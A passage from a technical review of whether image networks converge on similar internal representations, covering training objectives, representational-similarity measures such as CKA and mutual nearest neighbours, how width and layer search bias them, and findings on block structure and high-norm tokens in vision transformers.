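The second view starts from what training penalises. In supervised training, the loss for a photograph is −log p(c), where p(c) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 class scores from 2,048 activations, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. At most 999 of these differences are independent, so the activations can change in at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 independent directions without affecting the loss. The labels do not determine whether the network uses those directions to distinguish a sleeping tabby cat from a jumping one or gives every tabby cat the same 2,048 activations.

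Training on captions penalises the second solution. For each photograph in a batch, CLIP's loss includes −log of the probability given to the right caption. If a batch contains two photographs, captioned "a tabby asleep on a sofa" and "a tabby jumping off a wall", and the network represents them identically, it must assign the same caption probabilities to both. The probabilities of the two captions cannot add up to more than 1, so the average loss for the pair cannot fall below log 2, about 0.69. A network that records the pose or the setting can bring this loss close to zero. If both captions just read "my cat", recording those details does not reduce the loss.

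Self-supervised training such as DINOv2's also discourages identical representations of different cats, since it favours features that differ between photographs. The network can still ignore what changes between crops of the same photograph, such as the cat's size and position in the frame. This training preserves variation whether or not people care about it. Captions reflect human interests more closely, because people choose what to mention.

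The argument concerns what a network can discard in its final representation more than what it does discard. A supervised network must still recognise both sleeping and jumping cats, so its earlier layers may well contain features for pose. Evidence from trained models supports the general claim that the objective matters, but not this exact division. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether pairs of models that represent one set of images similarly also do so for other sets. Across 64 vision models, this consistency was greater for self-supervised models than for those trained on class labels or captions. Image-text models therefore behaved more like supervised ones than the argument from captions suggests. The study compared models only with each other, so it cannot show which objective brings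 them closer to people.

### Diverse data

The training images may matter as much as the objective. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. If the data vary too little, a network can memorise details, and training does not push it to learn features that apply more widely.

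They developed the idea while studying a convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels by rearranging a fixed set of objects. The researchers found interpretable features mainly in the third of five convolutional layers, where the network detected objects, which were also what varied between levels. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, and later layers seemed to contain mixtures that were hard to decipher.

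To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and two researchers rated the features. Averaged over both networks and both raters, 20% of features were interpretable with 100 levels, 14% with 1,000 and 84% with 100,000. All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so success in training did not explain the difference. But success on new levels also rose, from about 63% to 99%. If capability means performance on new levels, the experiment fits the convergence view just as well.

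The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen. They also stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and a network that plays a simple game is very different from an image classifier. The results of Colin and colleagues also seem to count against the hypothesis, because foundation models learn from far more varied images than networks trained on ImageNet alone. But Hilton and colleagues expect interpretable features only where the variation matters to the task, so they could reply that diversity alone is not enough.

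### Equal behaviour with different internals

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue against judging features by performance. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce representations with two faults, and that good performance can hide them. A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background.

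Their demonstration uses networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can draw each hidden unit's activity in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks behind them. For the second, they gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline,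 eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas changes in the copy only distort the picture.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy's features looked disorganised only because of superposition, in which features lie along directions across many units. They analysed other directions in the activations and changed many weights together in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways. These results distinguish fracture from simple superposition. A sparse autoencoder may separate features that share units, but it would not by itself join several mechanisms for one concept.

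Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared in the Picbreeder skull's ancestors long before anything resembled a skull, so later changes built on it, whereas gradient descent fitted the network to the finished picture from the start. In a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) suggest that a different objective can also help. They trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. The units of a network that drew a butterfly became visibly more regular. In a separate test on division with remainders, a transformer trained this way needed about a twelfth of the usual training steps to solve new problems. Both results support the view that the training signal shapes internal organisation, although neither task involves recognising photographs.

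The skull example shows that networks can behave the same way with very different internals, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in image classifiers. Each network learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might represent symmetry once and reuse it, but they leave that experiment to future work. Classifier architectures also encourage reuse, since a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere in the image. Picbreeder's visitors selected pictures they found appealing, so they helped to choose the symmetry that the researchers later found inside the network.

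Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) give more direct evidence on fracture, from real vision models. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, they examined whether 46 models represent the step from two to three in the same way for dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each type of image, they matched pictures of two with similar pictures of three and subtracted the activations. They then measured how well these differences pointed in one direction, where 1 means the same direction and about 0 means unrelated directions.

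In a supervised network, agreement within each type of image ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, but between types no above-chance value exceeded 0.05. The network had separate directions for "one more finger" and "one more dot". SigLIP's values between types ranged from 0.17 to 0.54, and CLIP's from 0.08 to 0.29. DINOv3, also a foundation model, reached only 0.12. This pattern favours captions, which use the word "three" for fingers and dots alike, over capability as the explanation. The models' training images also differed, so captions may not be the whole cause.

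The study also provides some evidence for convergence. Models with more consistent directions within each type of image tended to share them more between types, which suggests that representations may become less fractured as they improve. Sonthalia and colleagues examined only the final layer, so their results do not establish whether the computations in earlier layers are also separate.

### What the three views predict

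Some observations, such as greater similarity between networks, fit more than one view. This similarity could come from features that people also use or from patterns that only networks detect. The views differ more clearly on whether people can understand the features that networks share, and on what happens when researchers change the training but keep accuracy the same.

| Disputed point | Capability brings convergence | Capability leads away | Objective and data decide |
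|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores between networks | Rise with capability, whatever the training | May rise too, through patterns people cannot see | Depend more on shared objectives and data than on accuracy |
| Recurring features | More recur, and people recognise them | Many recur, but people do not recognise them | Recur mainly among networks with similar training |
| Human interpretability | Rises | Falls | Varies with the training, even at equal accuracy |
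| Human judgements and errors | Models come closer to people | Models move further from people | Models come closer only if the training rewards it |
| Brain recordings | The match improves | The match eventually worsens | The match depends on the training more than on accuracy |
| Training for human-likeness | Adds little to what capability brings anyway | Costs accuracy by removing useful patterns | Works, and need not cost accuracy |

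## How the similarity of two networks is measured, and how size distorts it

The three views differ first on whether networks become more alike as they improve. To test this, researchers need a score for how similar two networks are. Common scores can give conflicting results for the same pair, and some rise with network size alone, even when the networks have nothing in common.

### Why units cannot be matched by position

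Training starts from random weights, so nothing ties a feature to a particular unit. Unit 17 may detect fur in one ResNet-50 and wheels in another trained on the same photographs. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change a network's outputs, so a fair similarity score must ignore the order of the units.

Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying one of them by 100, need not change the answers either. More generally, if a layer produces the activations h and the next step multiplies them by a table of weights W, a second network can produce Vh, for any linear map V that can be undone, and multiply by WV⁻¹ to get the same results. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that neither the task nor any amount of data determines V. This freedom matters most in the penultimate layer, because only a weighted sum follows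 it.

V might reorder the units, rotate the activations, multiply them all by the same number, or stretch some directions more than others. Only the last changes the ratios between distances, so only it can change which images are closest together.

Researchers have to choose which of these differences to disregard. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, disregard rotations and reflections but not general linear maps, because a general map can stretch the arrangement of the images. Disregarding general linear maps too is reasonable if the question is what information a layer contains, since a later layer could undo the stretching.

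V can also depend on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues studied a simple linear network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. They proved that under an idealised form of gradient descent, the stretching still differs between two runs with different random starting weights, however much data they receive. Weight decay removes the difference. Two networks can therefore get a low similarity score because of a training detail that has no effect on what they can do.

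### Four scores and what they ignore

Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for another network. The tables may have different numbers of columns. Researchers usually start by subtracting each unit's average, so that every column averages zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together across the images:

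ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Since a and b can compensate for any invertible linear map, such maps don't change the score. This flexibility can make wide layers seem too similar. With five images and four activations per network, suitable weights can nearly always produce any five values that average zero, so CCA finds a perfect match between unrelated networks. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces this problem by first keeping only the directions along which each network's activations vary most. This also prevents directions that carry mostly noise from counting as much as important ones.

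Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances between images. For each network, researchers list the distance D between every pair of images, often taking 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations. They then rank the distances and correlate the two rankings:

RSA = corr(rank D_X, rank D_Y)

The score depends only on the order of the distances, so it is unaffected if one network squeezes all the large distances together.

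Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' kernels, whose entries are the summed products of two images' activations. If K = XXᵀ is the first network's kernel and L = YYᵀ the second's, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of images, including each image paired with itself. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling but not uneven stretching. Because large entries contribute most, it mainly reflects the broadest differences among the images.

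Mutual k-nearest neighbours discards even more detail. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of the k images closest to image i in each network, then for n images

mKNN = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the images in both sets. A made-up case with five images, k = 2 and a single activation per network is small enough to work by hand.

| Image | Activation in A | Activation in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
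|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0 | 0 | lynx, dog | dog, lynx | 2 |
| Lynx | 1 | 4 | tabby, dog | van, dog | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 1 | lynx, tabby | tabby, lynx | 2 |
| Van | 8 | 6 | bus, dog | lynx, bus | 1 |
| Bus | 10 | 9 | van, dog | van, lynx | 1 |

In network A, the lynx is at a distance of 1 from the tabby, 2 from the dog, 7 from the van and 9 from the bus. In network B, these distances are 4, 3, 2 and 5. The lynx's two nearest neighbours are therefore the tabby and the dog in A, and the van and the dog in B. Only the dog is in both pairs, so the lynx scores 1/2. Over all five images, the networks share 7 of 10 nearest neighbours, for a score of 0.70.

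The other methods give different scores for the same ten activations.

| Method | What it compares | Differences it ignores | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | best-correlated weighted sums of units | any invertible linear map | 0.88 |
| Linear CKA | similarities of all pairs of images | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.78 |
| RSA | order of all distances | rotation, and any distortion that keeps the order | 0.62 |
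| mKNN | which images are closest | any change that leaves each image's k neighbours the same | 0.70 |

Values in different rows cannot be compared, so a CKA of 0.78 does not indicate greater similarity than an mKNN of 0.70. Each value is also hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score. On five images with k = 2, each image's neighbours are two of the other four, so unrelated networks share half of them on average, for an mKNN of 0.5.

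### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers take the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, freeze both, and train only a simple layer, usually linear, that connects them. If the joined network classifies nearly as accurately as B, A's activations contain the information B's late layers need, in a form that the added layer can convert.

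Lenc and Vedaldi tried this in 2015 and found early convolutional layers more interchangeable than later ones, according to Koepke, Zverev and colleagues in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used the method to join well-trained networks of the same architecture with little loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labels and the other from images alone. Early layers from a network that was wider, had trained longer or had seen more data could improve a weaker network.

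These results fit the idea that good networks learn compatible representations. But the improvement shows only that the stronger network's activations contain what the weaker network's late layers need. They may also contain much that the joining layer discards. For example, if the stronger network has features for fur, wheels and printed text, and the weaker one uses only fur and wheels, the joining layer can multiply the text signal by zero.

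A successful stitch can also hide a difference in features. Suppose A detects wheels and B's late layers use a signal for the outline of a vehicle. Nearly every photograph that shows wheels also shows a vehicle's outline, and vice versa, so the joining layer can pass on A's wheel signal in place of B's outline signal. Accuracy barely changes, although the two networks would respond differently to a car whose wheels are hidden by deep snow. The joining layer is also trained on labels, so it may do part of the classification itself. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Smith and colleagues as evidence that networks can be functionally compatible even when their internal representations are not aligned.

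### Wide networks look alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić) identifies two ways that size alone raises similarity scores. One is through width, the number of activations in a layer.

To see how this happens with linear CKA, suppose two unrelated networks each assign d random numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1, to each of n images.

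1. An image's similarity to itself is a sum of d squares, or about d. The similarity of two different images is a sum of d products with random signs, which averages 0 and has an average square of d.
2. In the top of the CKA formula, each image's self-similarities contribute d × d, for a total of nd². The other products cancel out on average, because the networks are unrelated.
3. In the bottom, each network's squared similarities add up to nd² from the images paired with themselves and about n²d from the other pairs, or nd(n + d) altogether. The square root of the product of the two networks' totals is also nd(n + d).

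The score is therefore about

CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d)] = d / (n + d)

The calculation does not subtract averages. The project page of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the nearly identical formula d / (d + n − 1). By this formula, two unrelated networks score 0.43 on 1,024 images if they have 768 activations, the width of a ViT-B, and 0.60 if they have 1,536, the width of DINOv2's ViT-g. The scores rise with width because every image resembles itself in both networks, and in wide layers these self-similarities dominate the comparison.

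Width also inflates the score of networks whose activations are partly shared. If their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited images, the same arithmetic gives (d + 0.25n) / (d + n), which is 0.57 for 768 activations and 0.70 for 1,536. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of images, CKA in this setting approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true similarity.

Neighbour agreement doesn't have this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of an image's k neighbours in one network has a k / (n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, where n is the number of images. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01 at any width. When Gröger and colleagues tested the measures on random data, RSA also stayed near zero. It leaves out each image's similarity to itself and measures a correlation, which random distances don't systematically raise or lower.

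Activations in trained networks are not independent random numbers, so the figures of 0.43 and 0.60 overstate the problem for many real layers. Shi and colleagues give a more general formula, in which the chance level depends on the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary substantially. If two layers each have 768 activations but vary mainly along 50 directions, the chance level for 1,024 images is about 50/1,023, or 0.05.

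Bangachev and colleagues raise a more fundamental question, which is whether the explanation from random data applies to trained networks. If it did, the representations of different images should become closer to perpendicular as width increases. They did not find this in 30 models, although the directions that sparse autoencoders extracted did become closer to perpendicular. They suggest that width gives features more room and so reduces interference between them. If so, some of the greater similarity of wide networks would be real. But Gröger and colleagues also measured chance levels in pretrained networks, using pairs of DINOv2 models and pairs of supervised ViTs on the same 1,024 images. Chance levels rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88, so the inflation does occur in real networks.

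### Deep networks offer more chances to match

Researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks require 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks require 1,600.

The best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. If the scores varied independently around the same average, following a bell curve, the best of 144 would typically lie about 2.6 standard deviations above that average and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum for M comparisons is no higher than

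μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and C is a constant. The effects of depth and width add up. In a demonstration with 128 images on their project page, two unrelated models get a CKA of 0.825, of which 0.669 comes from width and 0.156 from searching over layers.

### Correcting scores by shuffling

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure the score the same two networks get when their images no longer correspond. They call this null calibration.

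1. Compute the score in the usual way, including any search for the best pair of layers. Call it s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's table, so that its activations for the cat are now paired with the other network's activations for, say, the bus. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the score again with the same search.
3. Repeat this K times. The paper uses between 200 and 500 shuffles.
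4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
5. Calculate the calibrated score, max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

A calibrated score of 0 means that the networks agree no more than shuffled ones might, and a score of 1 still means perfect agreement. The p-value measures how unusual the original score is:

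p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1)

If no shuffled score out of 200 reaches s, p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The five-image example is small enough to check all 120 possible pairings. The true pairing and 23 others share at least 7 of the 10 neighbours, so p = 24/120 = 0.2. The threshold is 0.9, and the calibrated score is 0. The apparently high agreement of 0.70 is therefore not evidence that networks A and B have anything in common.

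Calibration can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two narrow networks have a similarity score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.44, while two wide ones have a score of 0.68 and a threshold of 0.61. The calibrated scores are 0.11/0.56 = 0.20 for the narrow pair and 0.07/0.39 = 0.18 for the wide pair, so the narrow pair now scores slightly higher.

Shuffling leaves each network's activations unchanged and breaks only the link between the networks, so it requires no assumptions about how the activations are distributed. But it does require that the images be interchangeable. If the set contains groups of near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, researchers must take the groups into account when shuffling. The correction also cannot make up for an unrepresentative choice of images or networks. Many of the 78 image networks behind the original claim of convergence were trained on artificial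 pictures, and calibration would not make that sample more balanced.

### What remains after the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original study's comparison between vision and language models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. Their 204 pairs of models came from five families of vision models and three of language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability, where 1 would mean that scores rise in exact step with capability.

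| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely two networks' arrangements of images match after one is rotated to fit the other. The researchers computed this slower measure only for the pairs with DINOv2 models.

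After calibration, the trend in neighbour agreement was almost unchanged, while the trends in the two global measures shrank by about half. The paper reports no systematic increase with size in the calibrated global scores, which is a somewhat stronger claim than a correlation of 0.45 suggests. Calibration therefore weakened the evidence that stronger models agree more about the overall arrangement of images, but all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance on both kinds of measure.

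The models agreed on which images were close neighbours but not on how close they were. When the researchers used a version of CKA that counts only very small distances, the result for most pairs of models was indistinguishable from chance. They conclude that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

This test provides little direct evidence about image classifiers, because each pair contained a language model. Gröger and colleagues did not recalibrate the original trend among vision models. They compared vision models with each other only in the pairs of DINOv2 models and of supervised ViTs described above, to check that the correction grows with width, not to test whether stronger models are more alike. Calibration would probably change the trend among vision models little, because it was measured by neighbour agreement, whose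 chance level is only about 0.01. With CKA, the original authors had found only a very weak trend.

### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA. When researchers search for the best layers again after each shuffle, the threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which are those with the highest effective dimension. These may not be the layers that give the best real match. If the highest chance level grows faster than the best real score as models get larger, calibrated scores can fall even though the real match improves.

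In LLaMA-1, a family of language models, calibration turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the properties of the individual models. When they instead compared layers at a fixed position, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

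Their explanation does not cover all the evidence. A version of CKA that leaves out self-similarities has a chance level of zero in every layer, so by their own theory calibration should barely affect it. Yet in the results of Gröger and colleagues, calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. Using fixed layers can also bias the comparison, because the middle layer of a small model may not correspond to the middle layer of a large one.

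Networks could also share a great deal of global structure and still get a low CKA. Shi and colleagues prove this for two idealised networks that learn the same relationships with different contrastive objectives. If D is the squared distance between two images in the first network, the squared distance in the second is

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant of the objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.2 and 2 become 0.36 and 1.73. The second pair of images was ten times as far apart by this measure and is now less than five times as far, but it is still the more distant pair. Every image keeps the same neighbours and RSA stays at 1, while CKA falls below 1. A difference in training objective alone can therefore produce the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found. The proof covers only a simplified model, though, and Shi and colleagues report that some trained networks outside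 its assumptions contradicted several of their predictions.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a follow-up with videos and captions, also found that agreement weakens as the test becomes stricter about distance. All 143 pairs of video and language models agreed more than chance on both nearest neighbours and the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. When the lengths of shared links also had to match very closely, 86.0% of the pairs still agreed significantly on neighbours, but only 46.9% did on the tree. The tree may be a weaker measure of global structure than it seems, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image-caption pairs that Shi and colleagues examined, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees had in common.

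### Neighbours in a larger collection

The surviving evidence relies on neighbours chosen from only about a thousand images. In such a small set, an image's closest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two networks can agree simply because there is no better candidate. If the set contains just two pictures of cars, for example, nearly any network will make them neighbours. With thousands more cars, one network may choose a car in the same pose while another chooses the same model of car from a different angle.

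Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection from which they drew neighbours for DINOv2 and a language model. They kept the same 1,024 query images and removed duplicates. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, and agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. With a million pairs, agreement with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours no longer rose as language models got stronger.

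Chance cannot explain the fall, because correcting for it changes the original score by less than 0.01. But the results were stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was always 1% of the collection. The original test covered about the same share, with 10 neighbours out of 1,024 images. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. On their account, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was agreement about those broad categories.

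Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but attribute at least part of the fall to the changed scale of the test. With k fixed, the tenth neighbour is closer to the query image in a larger collection, so a small difference between the networks can replace it with another image. The two accounts are compatible, because a fixed k makes the test stricter as the collection grows, but networks that had fully converged would pass it at any size.

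Similarity scores depend on which images are used, as well as how many. Hosseini and colleagues rotated the representations of four large, differently trained ViTs to align them, then measured how far apart the networks placed each image. On the images where the ViTs agreed most, vision and language models were up to twice as similar as on a random selection. The disagreement among any three ViTs on an image also partly predicted how far the fourth departed from them, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. Two studies that use different images may therefore report different levels of convergence for the same networks.

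Brian Cheung, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote the original hypothesis, but that paper does not address the calibration results or the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, another of the original authors, for discussing their disagreements with them. Huh and colleagues had left room for such findings in the original paper by claiming only that different models arrive at similar representations, not identical ones.

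The result from Koepke and colleagues most relevant to image classifiers is their control experiment, which applied the same enlargement to pairs of models of the same kind, including DINOv2 with CLIP's image network. Agreement stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of 1 million and 15 million, where agreement between vision and language models had almost vanished. On ImageNet's validation photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 reached an RSA of about 0.82, and models from the same family about 0.95. Image networks with different training thus share much finer structure than the comparisons with language models suggest. But DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP are all highly capable, so their agreement does not show whether weaker image networks agree less.

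## What changes inside a network with size, architecture and training regime

Researchers compare networks layer by layer, ideally changing one thing at a time, because a single similarity score doesn't show which layers differ or why. Most finished models differ in several ways, so some of the clearest evidence about size comes from older, smaller networks that researchers trained for such comparisons.

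### Blocks of near-identical layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They increased either the depth, to as many as 164 layers on CIFAR-10, or the width, to as many as ten times the channels per layer, and kept the training images and objective the same. They then calculated CKA between every pair of layers within each network.

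In the larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers, called the block structure, had almost identical representations. The similarity scores came from a version of CKA that leaves out each image's similarity to itself, so CKA's upward bias in wide layers doesn't explain the block structure.

A network's absolute size did not determine whether it had a block. When Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on fewer images, narrower ones developed blocks too. Task difficulty also seems to matter. On CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, the block appeared only in deeper networks.

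Layers inside a block add little to the network's performance. Linear probe accuracy barely improved from one layer of the block to the next. Deleting layers from the middle of networks with a block also reduced accuracy only slightly.

Layers outside the blocks showed some similarity across networks trained from different random weights, but layers inside the blocks were very different. Under the convergence view, we would expect larger networks to resemble each other more than smaller ones do.

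One dominant direction in the activations explains both the similarity within a block and the difference between blocks. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. CKA can be written in terms of these components:

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² / √(Σ_i λ_i² · Σ_j μ_j²)

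Here λ_i is the variance along the first layer's component i, and u_i lists the position of every image along that component, scaled to length 1. μ_j and v_j are the same quantities for the second layer.

Suppose two layers each have 90% of their variance along one component and 10% along another. If they share the first component but their second components are unrelated, CKA is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.99. If they share only the second, it is 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.01. A block therefore looks uniform if all its layers share one large component, and two networks look unrelated if their largest components differ, even if they share smaller ones. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from each layer, the block almost disappeared.

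### A few images account for the block

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), by the same researchers, traced the dominant component to a small group of images. Most test images had small values along it, but some had values orders of magnitude larger. In one 164-layer ResNet, the images with the largest values all had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same architecture but different starting weights, they had white backgrounds.

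To confirm that colour was responsible, the researchers filled the whole frame with the colour of an image's top left pixel. Solid blue strongly activated the first network and solid white did not, while the second network showed the opposite pattern. Leaving out the 10% of test images with the largest values made the block disappear in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

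Nguyen and colleagues also prevented the block by adding a penalty during training whenever the first component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. This did not reduce accuracy, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly. Randomly changing the colours of the training images or starting from a pretrained network weakened the block. The penalty and the pretraining also made separately trained networks more similar. Some of the dissimilarity between large networks is therefore an avoidable side effect of ordinary training.

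These findings may not apply to foundation models, because the study concentrated on large networks trained on small datasets. The foundation models DINOv2 and DINOv3 are small for the amount of data they were trained on, judging roughly by parameters per training image. DINOv2 has about 8 and DINOv3 about 4, while ResNet-50 has about 20 when trained on ImageNet.

### Wide and deep networks make different mistakes

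In their first study, Nguyen and colleagues also trained 100 deep ResNets with 62 layers and 100 wide ones with 14 layers of twice the width, and compared their answers. The two groups had nearly the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10 but tended to misclassify different photographs. These differences were much larger than those between two groups of 100 networks with identical architectures.

When one stage of a ResNet-50 was made either wider or deeper, the wide and deep versions differed significantly in accuracy on 419 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Chance alone would produce about 50 such differences. Three of the five classes where the wide networks had the largest advantage were scenes: seashore, library and bookshop.

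| Group of ImageNet classes | Wide networks | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations (68 classes) | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods (62 classes) | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs (118 classes) | 81.6% | 81.6% |

The differences are tiny, and the researchers could detect them only because they trained many copies of each network. The results also don't explain why width should help with scenes. But the experiment shows that adding capacity in two different ways can produce networks with the same overall accuracy but slightly different strengths, even when they are trained on the same images with the same objective.

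### Background patches that store other information

Large vision transformers can give a few image patches tokens with unusually large norms. A token's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports these tokens at bright spots in the plain backgrounds of DINOv2's attention maps, which show how much weight each patch receives. In DINOv2's largest model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, which would be about six in a photograph of 256 patches.

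These tokens appeared where a patch looked almost the same as its neighbours, as in an even stretch of sky. To find out what they contained, the researchers trained linear probes on single tokens, some to recover a patch's position or pixels and others to classify the entire image.

| Probe on a single token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
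| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens contained less information about their own patches than other tokens did, and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to reuse the tokens of uninformative patches as storage.

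*Vision Transformers Need Registers* tested this by giving the network separate storage. The network was trained with a few extra tokens, called registers, that did not correspond to any patch and were discarded at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared, and the registers had large norms instead. In one comparison, a probe on a single register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in a model without registers. The information in ordinary patches hardly changed.

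Registers slightly raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy, from 84.3% to 84.8%. They helped much more with finding objects without labels, raising its score on one benchmark from 35.3 to 55.4. On the same benchmark, the score for DeiT-III, a supervised transformer, rose from 11.7 to 27.1, but the score for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fell from 38.8 to 37.1. The part of OpenCLIP's attention layers used in this test already filtered out the unusual tokens.

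The size at which high-norm patches appear varies between model families. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest, from ViT-L upwards, had them. In the largest, which has 40 layers, they emerged around layer 15 and only after the first third of training. DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had them at the smaller size B, but the ViT-B of the original DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, did not. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause them.

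Later researchers have questioned whether removing these patches requires retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) locates the units that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activations while the network runs, to imitate registers in an already trained model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) examines the problem across architectures and counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. This avoids a hand-picked norm cutoff, but every model then has outliers by definition, so the method cannot show the model size at which they first appear.

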